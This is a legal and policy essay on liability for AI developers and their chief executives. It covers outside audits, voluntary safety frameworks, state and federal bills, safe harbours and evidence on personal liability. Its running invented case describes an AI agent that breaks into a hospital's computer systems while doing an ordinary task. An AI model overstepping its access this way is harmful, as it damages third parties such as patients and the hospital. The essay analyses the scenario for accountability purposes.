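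A favourable report would be useful evidence that a developer took reasonable care, especially if the verifier had full access and examined the danger that later caused harm. Its value as evidence would fall quickly the more the harm differed from the danger examined. For example, a finding that a developer controls the risk of a billion-dollar disaster does not establish that it took reasonable care to prevent a $200 million one, because the verifier was not asked to assess smaller harms.

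Unfavourable reports may matter more. A verifier that wants to keep its licence has every reason to write down each weakness it finds, since a recorded warning is its best protection. If the developer then ignores the warning, the hospital's lawyers can use the record, except for anything the developer may redact. The hypothetical memo could go unnoticed with the chief safety officer, but the government would also have a verifier's report. The bill could do more here, because it would send the report to "the developer" without requiring it to reach the chief executive or the board.

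The outside auditor and the verifier would have to sign their reports, and the verifier's lead official would have to certify that nothing material was missing. The developer's chief executive would not have to sign anything, which reverses the arrangement in Sarbanes-Oxley. A short amendment could require the chief executive to certify that the assessors saw everything relevant and that the version they examined is the one on sale.

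The bill is still far from becoming law. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Trahan, a Democrat, is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, a Republican who has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

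The rewrite also changes what would happen to Illinois's SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, listed SB 315 among the laws the bill aimed to displace. Under the outline Trahan released on 19 November, state laws that protect the public better than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet published the full text. She will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

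### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have voluntarily given evaluators access while legislators argue. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

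OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike the hypothetical testers, METR's staff spend months inside the company, so they can notice that the product has changed since the last test. But bank examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it. Before citing an arrangement with OpenAI as evidence of care, a developer would also need to show that the arrangement covered the relevant danger.

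Embedded evaluators can also create evidence against the developer, as BHP's audits of Samarco did against BHP. This can tempt developers to buy a short test with a narrow brief instead. Courts can reduce that temptation by treating the narrow brief as a sign of carelessness.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to prevent people from reading too much into an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

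Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI generally. Level 2 requires more confidential information and a broader look at the company, and is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. If so, no frontier developer can now buy an audit that rules out the possibility that the company misled the auditor. A chief executive who relies on an audit is therefore relying partly on the company's own staff to have told the auditor the truth. Certification fills this gap in financial reporting.

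Brundage and colleagues also think that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect accounting firms. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits, but its warnings about how little current audits can establish do little to promote them.

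### The two-week test

In the invented case, the outside test is good evidence that the chief executive was not reckless, since people who don't care about a danger rarely pay someone to look for it. It is much weaker evidence of reasonable care. If the report stated plainly that the agent was tested without internet tools and the chief executive read it, the mismatch with the product was as visible as the one in Centro's accounts. If the chief safety officer told the chief executive only that outsiders had tested the agent, the chief executive has a better excuse, though Justice Middleton's reply about board papers suggests that a chief executive should not settle for so little information. The testing firm is probably safe from liability if it clearly described the limits of its work. The company's best remaining argument is about causation. The hospital must show that a proper test would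 probably have revealed the agent's tendency to break in, which should not be difficult given the memo from the company's own staff.

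## Voluntary frameworks and industry codes as a defence

The chief executive's last defence in the invented case is that staff did everything the company's published safety framework required. If other developers work in much the same way, the company can add that it met industry standards. Shipping lines, factories and hospitals made this argument long before AI developers did. Courts usually accept ordinary practice as evidence that a defendant took reasonable care, but they can decide that a whole industry has been careless.

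### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather. By the next afternoon they were in a gale, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow off the New Jersey coast. Radio forecasts had predicted stronger winds. The master of another tow had heard the gist of the morning forecast and put in to the anchorage, and three more tows followed. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* carried radios, but these were private sets that the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked, and they did not work.

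In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable because working radios would have brought them the forecasts in time to take shelter, even though most coastal lines did not supply radios. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually whatever careful people in the trade already do. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices (quoted in Whitney's *Case brief*), and that some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if the whole trade does so.

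Hand found that there was no custom to overrule, since one line supplied radios and the others left the matter to their crews, and that those who thought a radio necessary were right. Later law nevertheless adopted his broader point. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, following custom is evidence of care but "does not preclude a finding of negligence". Departing from custom in a way that increases the risk is evidence of carelessness, but is not conclusive either. Custom here includes standards written by private organisations and recommendations from government agencies, so an AI safety code can count.

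This helps the hypothetical developer less than it might hope. If its rivals test agents with the tools customers will use, its two-week test fell below industry custom. If no rival does so, the hospital can cite Hand and argue that the whole industry is too lax. The hospital would still have to show that a better test was practical. Hand noted that a radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. An agent with live internet access, however, might attack somebody during the test. This is a serious objection to testing on the open internet, but the developer could have used a simulated network, or released the agent without internet tools until it had tested them.

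Doctors have traditionally had a more favorable rule in malpractice cases, where, as H2O explains, professional custom sets the standard of care. AI developers could argue for the same rule because their work is just as hard for jurors to judge. But UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* reports that even for doctors, the American Law Institute now treats custom as informing the standard without determining it. AI developers also have a weaker claim to the old rule. Medical customs come from a licensed profession with long experience of patient outcomes, while the companies selling the models wrote the first AI safety frameworks only in 2023.

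### Obeying a statute and breaking one

Complying with a law is not a complete defence to a negligence claim either. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, complying with an industry code or a government rule is evidence of ordinary care but "not conclusive". According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, courts treat safety laws as minimum standards, so breaking one can be negligence in itself, while obeying it is only evidence of care. Critics have urged courts and legislatures to give compliance more weight, particularly in lawsuits over defective products, but the Restatement's drafters declined to do so.

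Under *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), breaking a statute amounts to negligence only if the legislature designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Even then, the defendant may be excused, for example if it took reasonable care in trying to comply. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks the statute. The hospital could hardly rely on such a breach to show negligence, since SB 53 is aimed at far larger disasters. Victims of such a disaster would have a better argument, but a court would still have to accept that the legislature meant a company's own document to set the standard.

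### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already carry legal force through negligence law. American courts consider what practice would be reasonable, not merely what is common, so a company could lose a lawsuit partly because it ignored a framework that no regulator required it to follow.

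That could happen, but "legal force" overstates it, because a judge may let jurors see the NIST framework and the jurors may give it a great deal of weight or none. Kierans and colleagues also rely on the tugboat case, which they read somewhat loosely. They describe going without a radio as common practice and say the decision depended on comparing the cost of a radio with the cost of the lost cargo. Hand found no settled practice and did not make that calculation, although he observed that radios were cheap and useful. He set out his formula for weighing the burden of a precaution against the expected harm in 1947, in another case about a barge. The tugboat case shows that a judge can demand more than an industry's usual practice, but it is weaker support for the claim that a judge will enforce a voluntary document.

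The NIST framework is also too general to help jurors much in deciding whether a two-week test without internet tools was enough. Kierans and colleagues themselves propose six additions to it, such as a requirement to record the reasons for trading off one risk against another, and guidance on preventing "strategic overlooking", the habit of ignoring awkward facts. This habit contributed to the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

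They are more persuasive about record-keeping. They cite nuclear industry research in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thorough documentation of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. BHP's records of the Mariana dam had the opposite effect, but they showed that the company knew about warning signs and kept building. Good records probably help careful companies and hurt careless ones, but a company's lawyers have to decide how much to write down before anyone knows whether the company has been careful.

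### Promises that can be used against the company

A published framework can also make its author easier to sue. In negligence cases, US courts generally let jurors see a company's own safety rules, but do not treat breaking them as negligence in itself, because that would make companies with the most demanding rules the easiest to beat. If the invented company had promised in its framework to test agents with all their tools, the broken promise would be strong evidence that a better test was practical and that the company knew it was necessary.

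A promise can occasionally create a duty. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who takes on a service for another, knowing that it is necessary to protect third parties, can be liable to them for doing it carelessly. The claimant must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty owed to the third party, or that someone relied on the service. The hospital probably never read the framework, so reliance would be hard to prove. The rule also covers only physical harm to people or their property, so it would exclude much of the hospital's loss. A customer that bought the agent because of its advertised testing, and left its own systems less protected as a result, would have a stronger claim.

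SB 53 goes further by making the framework an enforceable obligation. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the law as taking a "very light-touch approach". Large developers must explain how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors and decide on releases, but the law does not prescribe the answers. A developer could comply by honestly describing a weak process, though it must then follow the process it publishes. It can still lower its standards later, but if the change is material it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

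Late amendments weakened the law by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, and narrowing the ban on misleading statements. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they follow their frameworks, but a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances is exempt. A chief executive who announces "we follow our framework" on the word of the chief safety officer could use that exemption, though the statement would be less reasonable if the chief executive had no way to check it.

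SB 53 requires a large developer to give its safety staff a way to report serious dangers anonymously, to update the person who reported a danger every month on its investigation, and to share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Whoever wrote the missing memo may not have used this channel, which covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53. But a warning that an agent might break into other people's systems could well concern a catastrophic risk, even if the harm that later occurred was smaller. If the memo did go through the channel and the chief executive still heard nothing, the company's compliance would be in doubt.

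A company whose conduct does not match its framework also risks being accused of deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It acted against Facebook over broken privacy promises, which led to a settlement in 2011 and a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating that settlement. In July 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement on AI models that suppress accurate answers. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) calls the proposal's theory of deception "fairly aggressive". The proposal concerns bias, but a company's claim to have tested an agent thoroughly is more like an ordinary advertising claim than a model's answers are.

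California courts dealt with a similar problem in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, which appeared in press releases, letters and advertisements. The state's supreme court held by four votes to three that false statements of fact about a company's own operations, aimed at its customers, could break California's laws on false advertising and unfair competition. The parties later settled for $1.5 million. A safety framework also consists of statements about a company's operations, although much of it describes intentions, which are harder to prove false. The hospital could not easily bring such a claim itself, because California voters have since limited these lawsuits to people who lost money through the unfair practice.

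### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed (Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk. The accord says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

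1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that prevent them from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

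Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police one another (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. *Trump's AI Accord* (National Law Review) notes that it also does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor or require anyone to publish the audits. It gives board committees no instructions for handling a bad report. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

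The wording is also weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States notes that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" have the four layers. Government lawyers would strike both words from an enforceable agreement, because nobody can show that a company has breached a term written that way. But according to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, the text also describes the companies as committed to the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them.

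The accord could still matter in court. It states the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A signatory would find it awkward to argue later that safety was its auditor's job, because the document it signed gives the auditor a role but leaves responsibility with the company. The statement is a belief, not a legal duty, and it does not make the chief executive personally responsible.

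The first layer may be more useful to the hospital, because it describes the hospital's accident almost exactly. The six companies that signed it acknowledged that models may break into other people's systems and that developers should have controls against this. If the hypothetical company had signed, its lawyers could hardly argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. Even if it had not, the hospital could offer the accord as evidence of what leading companies thought reasonable, much as Hand relied on the one line that put radios on its tugs.

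### What signing the EU Code achieves

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Commitment 8 covers who oversees risk inside a company, has a firmer legal basis than the accord. The EU AI Act places safety duties on providers of the most capable models and lets them rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until formal technical standards, now in development, are published. A company that follows those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. The Code gives no such presumption, and its text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

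Signing the Code mainly affects a company's dealings with the European Commission, which enforces these duties. The Commission can check whether a signatory follows the Code, while a company that does not sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must consider commitments made under the Code when it sets the amount, but a company that signs the Code and then ignores it can expect little benefit.

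None of this protects a company from a victim's lawsuit, because the AI Act does not give signatories immunity under national negligence laws. A judge could also treat the Code as a description of what a careful developer does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU's idea of systemic risk includes disruption to infrastructure, while current US state bills set very high thresholds for deaths or damage. The $200 million attack on a hospital therefore falls below SB 53's threshold but might be a harm that a signatory had agreed to assess.

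The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They make producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. A producer can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, but following a voluntary code does not qualify. The rules compensate only individuals and exclude damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so injured patients could claim but the hospital could not.

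### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour would give a framework the protective power it lacks under negligence law. A developer that met certain conditions, such as passing an inspection or publishing its safety plans, would be shielded from some or all lawsuits. There are good arguments for this, though it can sound like a gift to the industry.

Negligence law does not specify in advance how much care is enough. A jury decides after the accident, knowing what went wrong, and juries in different states may disagree. A developer that spends heavily on safety can still lose in court, which weakens its incentive to spend. Lawsuits also come too late to prevent the first disaster, and the threat of them is weakest for the worst disasters because a company cannot pay more than it has. The public might be safer if a legislature limited developers' liability in return for precautions that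 an inspector verifies before release, even though some victims would lose a claim.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a "heightened standard of care". Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks that the technology changes too fast for a single government regulator, and that competing private bodies could try different methods. These bodies could also pass safety information between rival companies that might break competition law by sharing it directly. They would examine the whole company instead of each model, because developers now update models almost weekly.

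The protection Ball proposes would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, so a certified company could still face a deception case over its own framework. It would cover only misuse by users, which is the easiest kind of liability to justify removing because another person chose to do the harm. If an agent breaks into a hospital while doing an ordinary job for a customer, the product has failed, and Ball's proposal would leave the developer liable. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, when he wrote the paper.

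Safe harbours already exist in cybersecurity. Since 2018, an Ohio business that keeps a written cybersecurity programme based on a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has been able to use it as a defence against tort claims over data breaches. But there is no equally settled list of what makes an AI agent safe, whereas cybersecurity frameworks had been in use for years and listed many specific controls, such as file encryption, that an expert can check.

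Kierans and colleagues suggest a different model, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry pays after an accident. In exchange, operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and in a serious accident they give up the defence that they were not careless. The law limits victims' compensation but makes them much more likely to receive some. A safe harbour for AI developers that required no insurance or fund would take away victims' claims without giving them anything in return.

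### Two state bills

California's SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, resembled Ball's idea. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI developers, and in early versions a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself against claims for injury and property damage. That protection was broader than Ball's, which covered only misuse by users. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025 and has not become law.

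The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), introduced by Senator Bill Cunningham in February 2026, offered developers more protection while requiring less of them. It would have excused them from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before release, publish a report on the model, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

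| Proposal | What the developer has to do | What it gets | Effect on the hospital's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private governance | Join voluntarily and meet a certifier's heightened standard | Protection from tort claims over users' misuse | None, unless a user directed the break-in |
| SB 813, early versions | Obtain a certificate from an approved private body | Help in defending injury and property claims | Harder to win if the company was certified |
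| SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a report, follow the protocol before release, and avoid recklessness | No liability for critical harms | None, unless at least 100 people died or were seriously injured |

SB 3444 set a low standard for the protocol. It only had to be a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and thresholds. The bill set no minimum quality for the tests, and no outside body would have checked the protocol. Developers had to follow it only before release, so one that stopped monitoring its model the day after release could still have qualified unless its conduct was reckless. A developer could also skip the new paperwork if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

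A developer with a similar protocol would also have counted as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or to let a federal agency test its models. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so several companies might have qualified with little extra effort. This shortcut was badly drafted. It treats the developer as having complied with the whole subsection that contains the ban on reckless conduct, so a company could argue that signing the EU Code excused even recklessness. A judge might well reject that reading because it would leave the ban with little effect. But the bill's synopsis is just as ambiguous, and the legislature should not have left the point to a judge. The Code would have done more for a developer in Illinois than it does in the EU.

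OpenAI backed the Illinois bill SB 3444 in the spring of 2026 as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping AI widely available. Anthropic, which wanted transparency laws to keep companies accountable as well, opposed the bill. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, saw no reason to reduce AI companies' liability. Illinois lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which requires annual outside audits.

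Defenders of such a bill can fairly point out that a company found reckless would still have to pay, and that victims of a terrorist who used a chatbot would struggle to prove that the chatbot caused their injuries even without the bill. This argument is reasonable for weapons but much weaker for a model that commits a crime by itself, because there is no terrorist to sue. The bill would also have left the developer liable for carelessness that injured 99 people but not if the same carelessness injured 100, which is hard to defend on any theory of deterrence.

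### The framework and the hospital

In the invented case, without a safe harbour, the company can show jurors that it had a framework and followed it. That makes the company look more careful than one with no procedures, and helps it answer any charge of recklessness. But if the framework allowed staff to test an agent without the tools it would have on release, the hospital can argue that the framework was carelessly designed. The chief executive can cite the framework as evidence of a sensible process, but that does not explain why nobody asked whether the test matched the product.

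Ball's safe harbour would change little, because no user asked the agent to attack the hospital. Early versions of SB 813 could have helped the company if a private body had certified it. The dispute would then have been about whether the certifier knew about the internet tools. SB 3444 would not have applied to a $200 million loss unless at least 100 patients were killed or seriously injured.

If the break-in had spread to other hospitals and caused $1 billion of property damage, SB 3444 would have protected the company unless it was reckless, and the memo would have been the most important document in the case. The hospitals would have had to persuade a court to treat the chief safety officer's knowledge as the company's. They could also have sued the subsidiary and the chief executive, because the bill protected only developers, defined as those who had trained a frontier model. A subsidiary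 that only ran the agent would not have qualified, and an executive who approved its release probably wouldn't have either, so the chief executive could have had less protection than the company.

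## Whether personal liability makes organisations safer

Some people want the law to leave a chief executive more exposed to liability than the company, as a deterrent. They argue that fines change little because companies absorb them as a cost of doing business. They also argue that an executive who could personally lose money or go to prison asks more questions about safety, and that staff who expect those questions report bad news sooner.

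Tsetis, an investor, wants AI executives to face personal liability. He points out that penalties are often a small fraction of a company's turnover, while its leaders can make billions from a decision that puts the public at risk. California's SB 53 is an example of such a small penalty. Its maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that counts as a large developer. But larger fines could also address this problem. Personal liability is clearly better only where no fine would be enough, for example because the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or because a founder cares more about winning the AI race than about money.

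His evidence for the other steps comes from Nutrafol, the supplement company he co-founded. He recalls that personal exposure makes a leader worry about dangers missing from the safety checklist, insist on hearing about problems early, and slow down or refuse even when that costs money. The hypothetical company lacked the first habit, because everybody followed the framework and nobody asked about the internet tools. But this is one man's account of his own company, and he may have been careful even without that exposure. His investments in AI companies also give him a financial reason to want those companies to look accountable, since he thinks accountability won Nutrafol its customers' trust and could do the same for AI, and a financial reason to oppose rules that would cost them a lot.

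His proposal to punish leaders for ignoring warnings undermines part of his argument, because a leader who fears punishment may prefer not to receive warnings.

### What British bankers told their regulator

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which ties named bankers to written responsibilities, is a useful test because it applies to the leaders of large, complicated companies. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on a survey of a sample of 140 banks and insurers, interviews with practitioners and the regulator's own data. Among those responding, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. In a separate survey, about 70% of the regulator's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

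These are opinions that the firms gave to their own supervisor, and the Prudential Regulation Authority admitted that this called for caution. Who asked the questions matters more than the size of the sample, which Reid criticises in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* for covering less than 10% of the industry's 1,500 firms. The Financial Conduct Authority's 2019 review has the same weakness, since it relied mainly on interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms, according to Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019).

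An independent staff survey by the Banking Standards Board is more convincing. The share of bank employees who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the regime began in 2016, so there is no earlier trend for comparison, and the survey covered a wider range of employees over time, which could account for part of the rise.

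In about four and a half years, firms notified the regulator of only 16 conduct cases involving senior managers, although there were about 7,850 senior posts. That might mean the threat of personal liability deters misconduct, or that firms seldom report their own leaders. Firms also cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the regulator could not show that the regime had increased this existing practice. It also did not measure whether British banks had fewer failures or scandals than they would have had without the regime. TSB's disastrous change of computer platform happened two years after the regime began.

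### Workplace deaths in South Korea

In South Korea, researchers can study the effect of personal liability using death counts rather than opinions. The Serious Accidents Punishment Act, under which business leaders can go to prison, took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth more than 5 billion won. It has covered most smaller workplaces since January 2024.

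The yearly totals below come from Kyunghyang Shinmun, Asia Business Daily's *Last Year, 589 Industrial Accident Deaths... 1.5% Decrease Amid Construction Slump* and Financial News (2026). The nine-month totals come from Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026).

| Year | Deaths, full year | Deaths, January to September |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 644 | 510 |
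| 2023 | 598 | 459 |
| 2024 | 589 | 443 |
| 2025 | 605 | 457 |
| 2026 | not yet known | 366 |

The yearly number of deaths fell by 6% between 2022 and 2025. The labour ministry began this count only in 2022, when the Act was already in force, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Older figures, based on workers' compensation insurance, count deaths differently. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that, by the older measure, the death rate fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021. Korean workplaces had been getting much safer for two decades without the Act, so a modest further fall is weak evidence that it worked.

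The Act's staggered start allows a better test. In the American Journal of Industrial Medicine, Park, Woo and Lee used accident statistics for 2017 to 2023 to compare enterprises that the Act covered from 2022 with smaller ones that it did not yet cover. If the Act worked, the covered group should have improved more. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths. Disease rates did fall significantly in construction, which is surprising so early because many occupational diseases take years to develop. The study covers only two years of enforcement, when courts had decided few cases. Smaller firms may also have become more careful because they knew the Act would soon cover them, which would hide some of its effect.

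The South Korean parliament's research service reported in August 2025 that deaths had fallen significantly only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. The Act had covered workplaces of that size since 2024, so it could have caused the fall. But small workplaces also accounted for most of the fall in 2023, before the Act applied to them, and the government declined to credit the Act for that earlier fall.

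The research service thought weak enforcement was part of the problem. Of the 1,252 cases it examined, 73% were still under investigation. Courts suspended 85.7% of prison sentences, and the average fine was 72.8 million won, roughly $50,000. Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports that the convictions of 39 executives and managers became final in the first half of 2026. Only one went straight to prison, and 36 received suspended sentences. Asia Business Daily reports that none of the 31 early rulings counted by the Korea Employers Federation involved a company with 1,000 or more employees. The Korean figures therefore cannot show how quick, predictable punishment would affect large companies, because punishment in Korea has been slow, usually mild, and mostly imposed on the heads of smaller firms.

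The sharpest fall came in 2026, when deaths from January to September dropped by 19.9%, four years after the Act. Enforcement had changed more recently. *South Korea sharpens labour and safety enforcement in 2026* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for many more labour inspectors and more targeted inspections. Some observers instead credit a slump in construction, where the insured workforce had shrunk for 38 consecutive months, but the ministry says the number of building sites had grown. Under either explanation, the timing does not support the 2022 Act as the main cause.

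President Lee Jae-myung drew a similar conclusion in October. According to 세계일보's *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나*, he said that punishing people after an accident has little effect, and that a company that profits from neglecting safety should lose more than it gains. From 2027, a company where three or more workers die in a year can face a surcharge of up to 5% of its operating profit. The surcharge will test the first step of the deterrence argument by making the company's fine too large to ignore.

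Korean companies did change how they manage safety. *중대재해처벌법 효과성 연구* (이승우 and 박현아, 2025), a study for a trade union research institute, examined five workplaces and surveyed 365 safety staff, 160 on the union side and 205 on the management side. About 44% of each group thought the Act had improved safety management, and fewer than 17% of either disagreed. In the five workplaces, leaders had given safety departments more staff, money and authority. The management side also thought that safety information had become more open, which is the closest these Korean studies come to showing that bad news travels faster. But the respondents were describing safety systems rather than accidents, and the intensity of work in the five workplaces had hardly changed.

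Park and Hahn (2024), in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, offer a possible reason why better systems may not save lives. In their game-theory model, punishing executives more heavily does not guarantee fewer accidents, and the effect depends on how much control executives have over what workers do.

### Signing the accounts

Research on American executives who certify their companies' accounts has produced mixed results. In June 2002, shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large firms to certify their figures by 14 August. If investors thought a personal signature made accounts more reliable, shares in certifying firms should have risen. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* reports no reaction, either for firms that certified or those that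 did not. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports gains, on average, for firms that certified. Even if the studies agreed, they would only show what investors believed, and investors can be wrong about whether accounts are honest.

*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that firms that volunteered a certification were less likely to inflate their earnings. But honest firms have the least to lose by volunteering, so this does not show that compulsory signatures make dishonest firms report more honestly.

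*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers on the whole Act. Surveys of informed people suggested that financial reporting had improved, but the direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies. The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014) summarises the review as finding that it is hard to show the Act was beneficial overall, though many of its critics' worst predictions did not come true.

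*The certification effect of new legislation* gives a reason to worry about copying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for AI. It compares firms subject to one of the Act's main provisions with firms that were temporarily, and largely arbitrarily, exempt. After the Act, exempt firms became 45% more likely to replace their chief executives when they announced corrections to their accounts. The proposed explanation is that meeting a demanding legal standard makes a company look legitimate, which eases the pressure to act against its leaders. The comparison is better designed than most in this field, but it measures whether chief executives were replaced, not whether accounts became more accurate.

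### From building sites to AI releases

None of these studies examined AI companies. The main AI laws do not make executives personally liable, so researchers have had no such rule to study, and the lawsuits against Sam Altman and other executives are too recent to provide much evidence.

The Korean results may understate what personal liability could do in AI. Many of the Korean deaths came from falls, collisions and crushing accidents, far from head office. A chief executive who personally approves a release has much more control over the dangerous decision, which matters on Park and Hahn's reasoning. But serious AI accidents may be rare and very large. South Korea has several hundred deaths a year to count and still struggles to tell whether its law works, so a government that waited for AI disasters to measure the effect of a liability rule would learn far too late. It would have to look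 at earlier signs, such as whether a warning like the missing memo reaches the chief executive and how often a warning delays a release.

### How it could backfire

Fear of punishment might lead executives to avoid learning about risks. The law partly addresses this. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. That test would cover a chief executive who told staff to keep bad news off paper, but not the one in the invented case, who never asked. New Zealand's duty to find out covers both. The objection is therefore strong against a rule like Tsetis's, which punishes only knowing misconduct, and much weaker against a negligence standard. Even under a negligence standard, lawyers may advise executives to take warnings by phone. Courts can discourage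 that by treating missing written records as a sign that nobody was checking.

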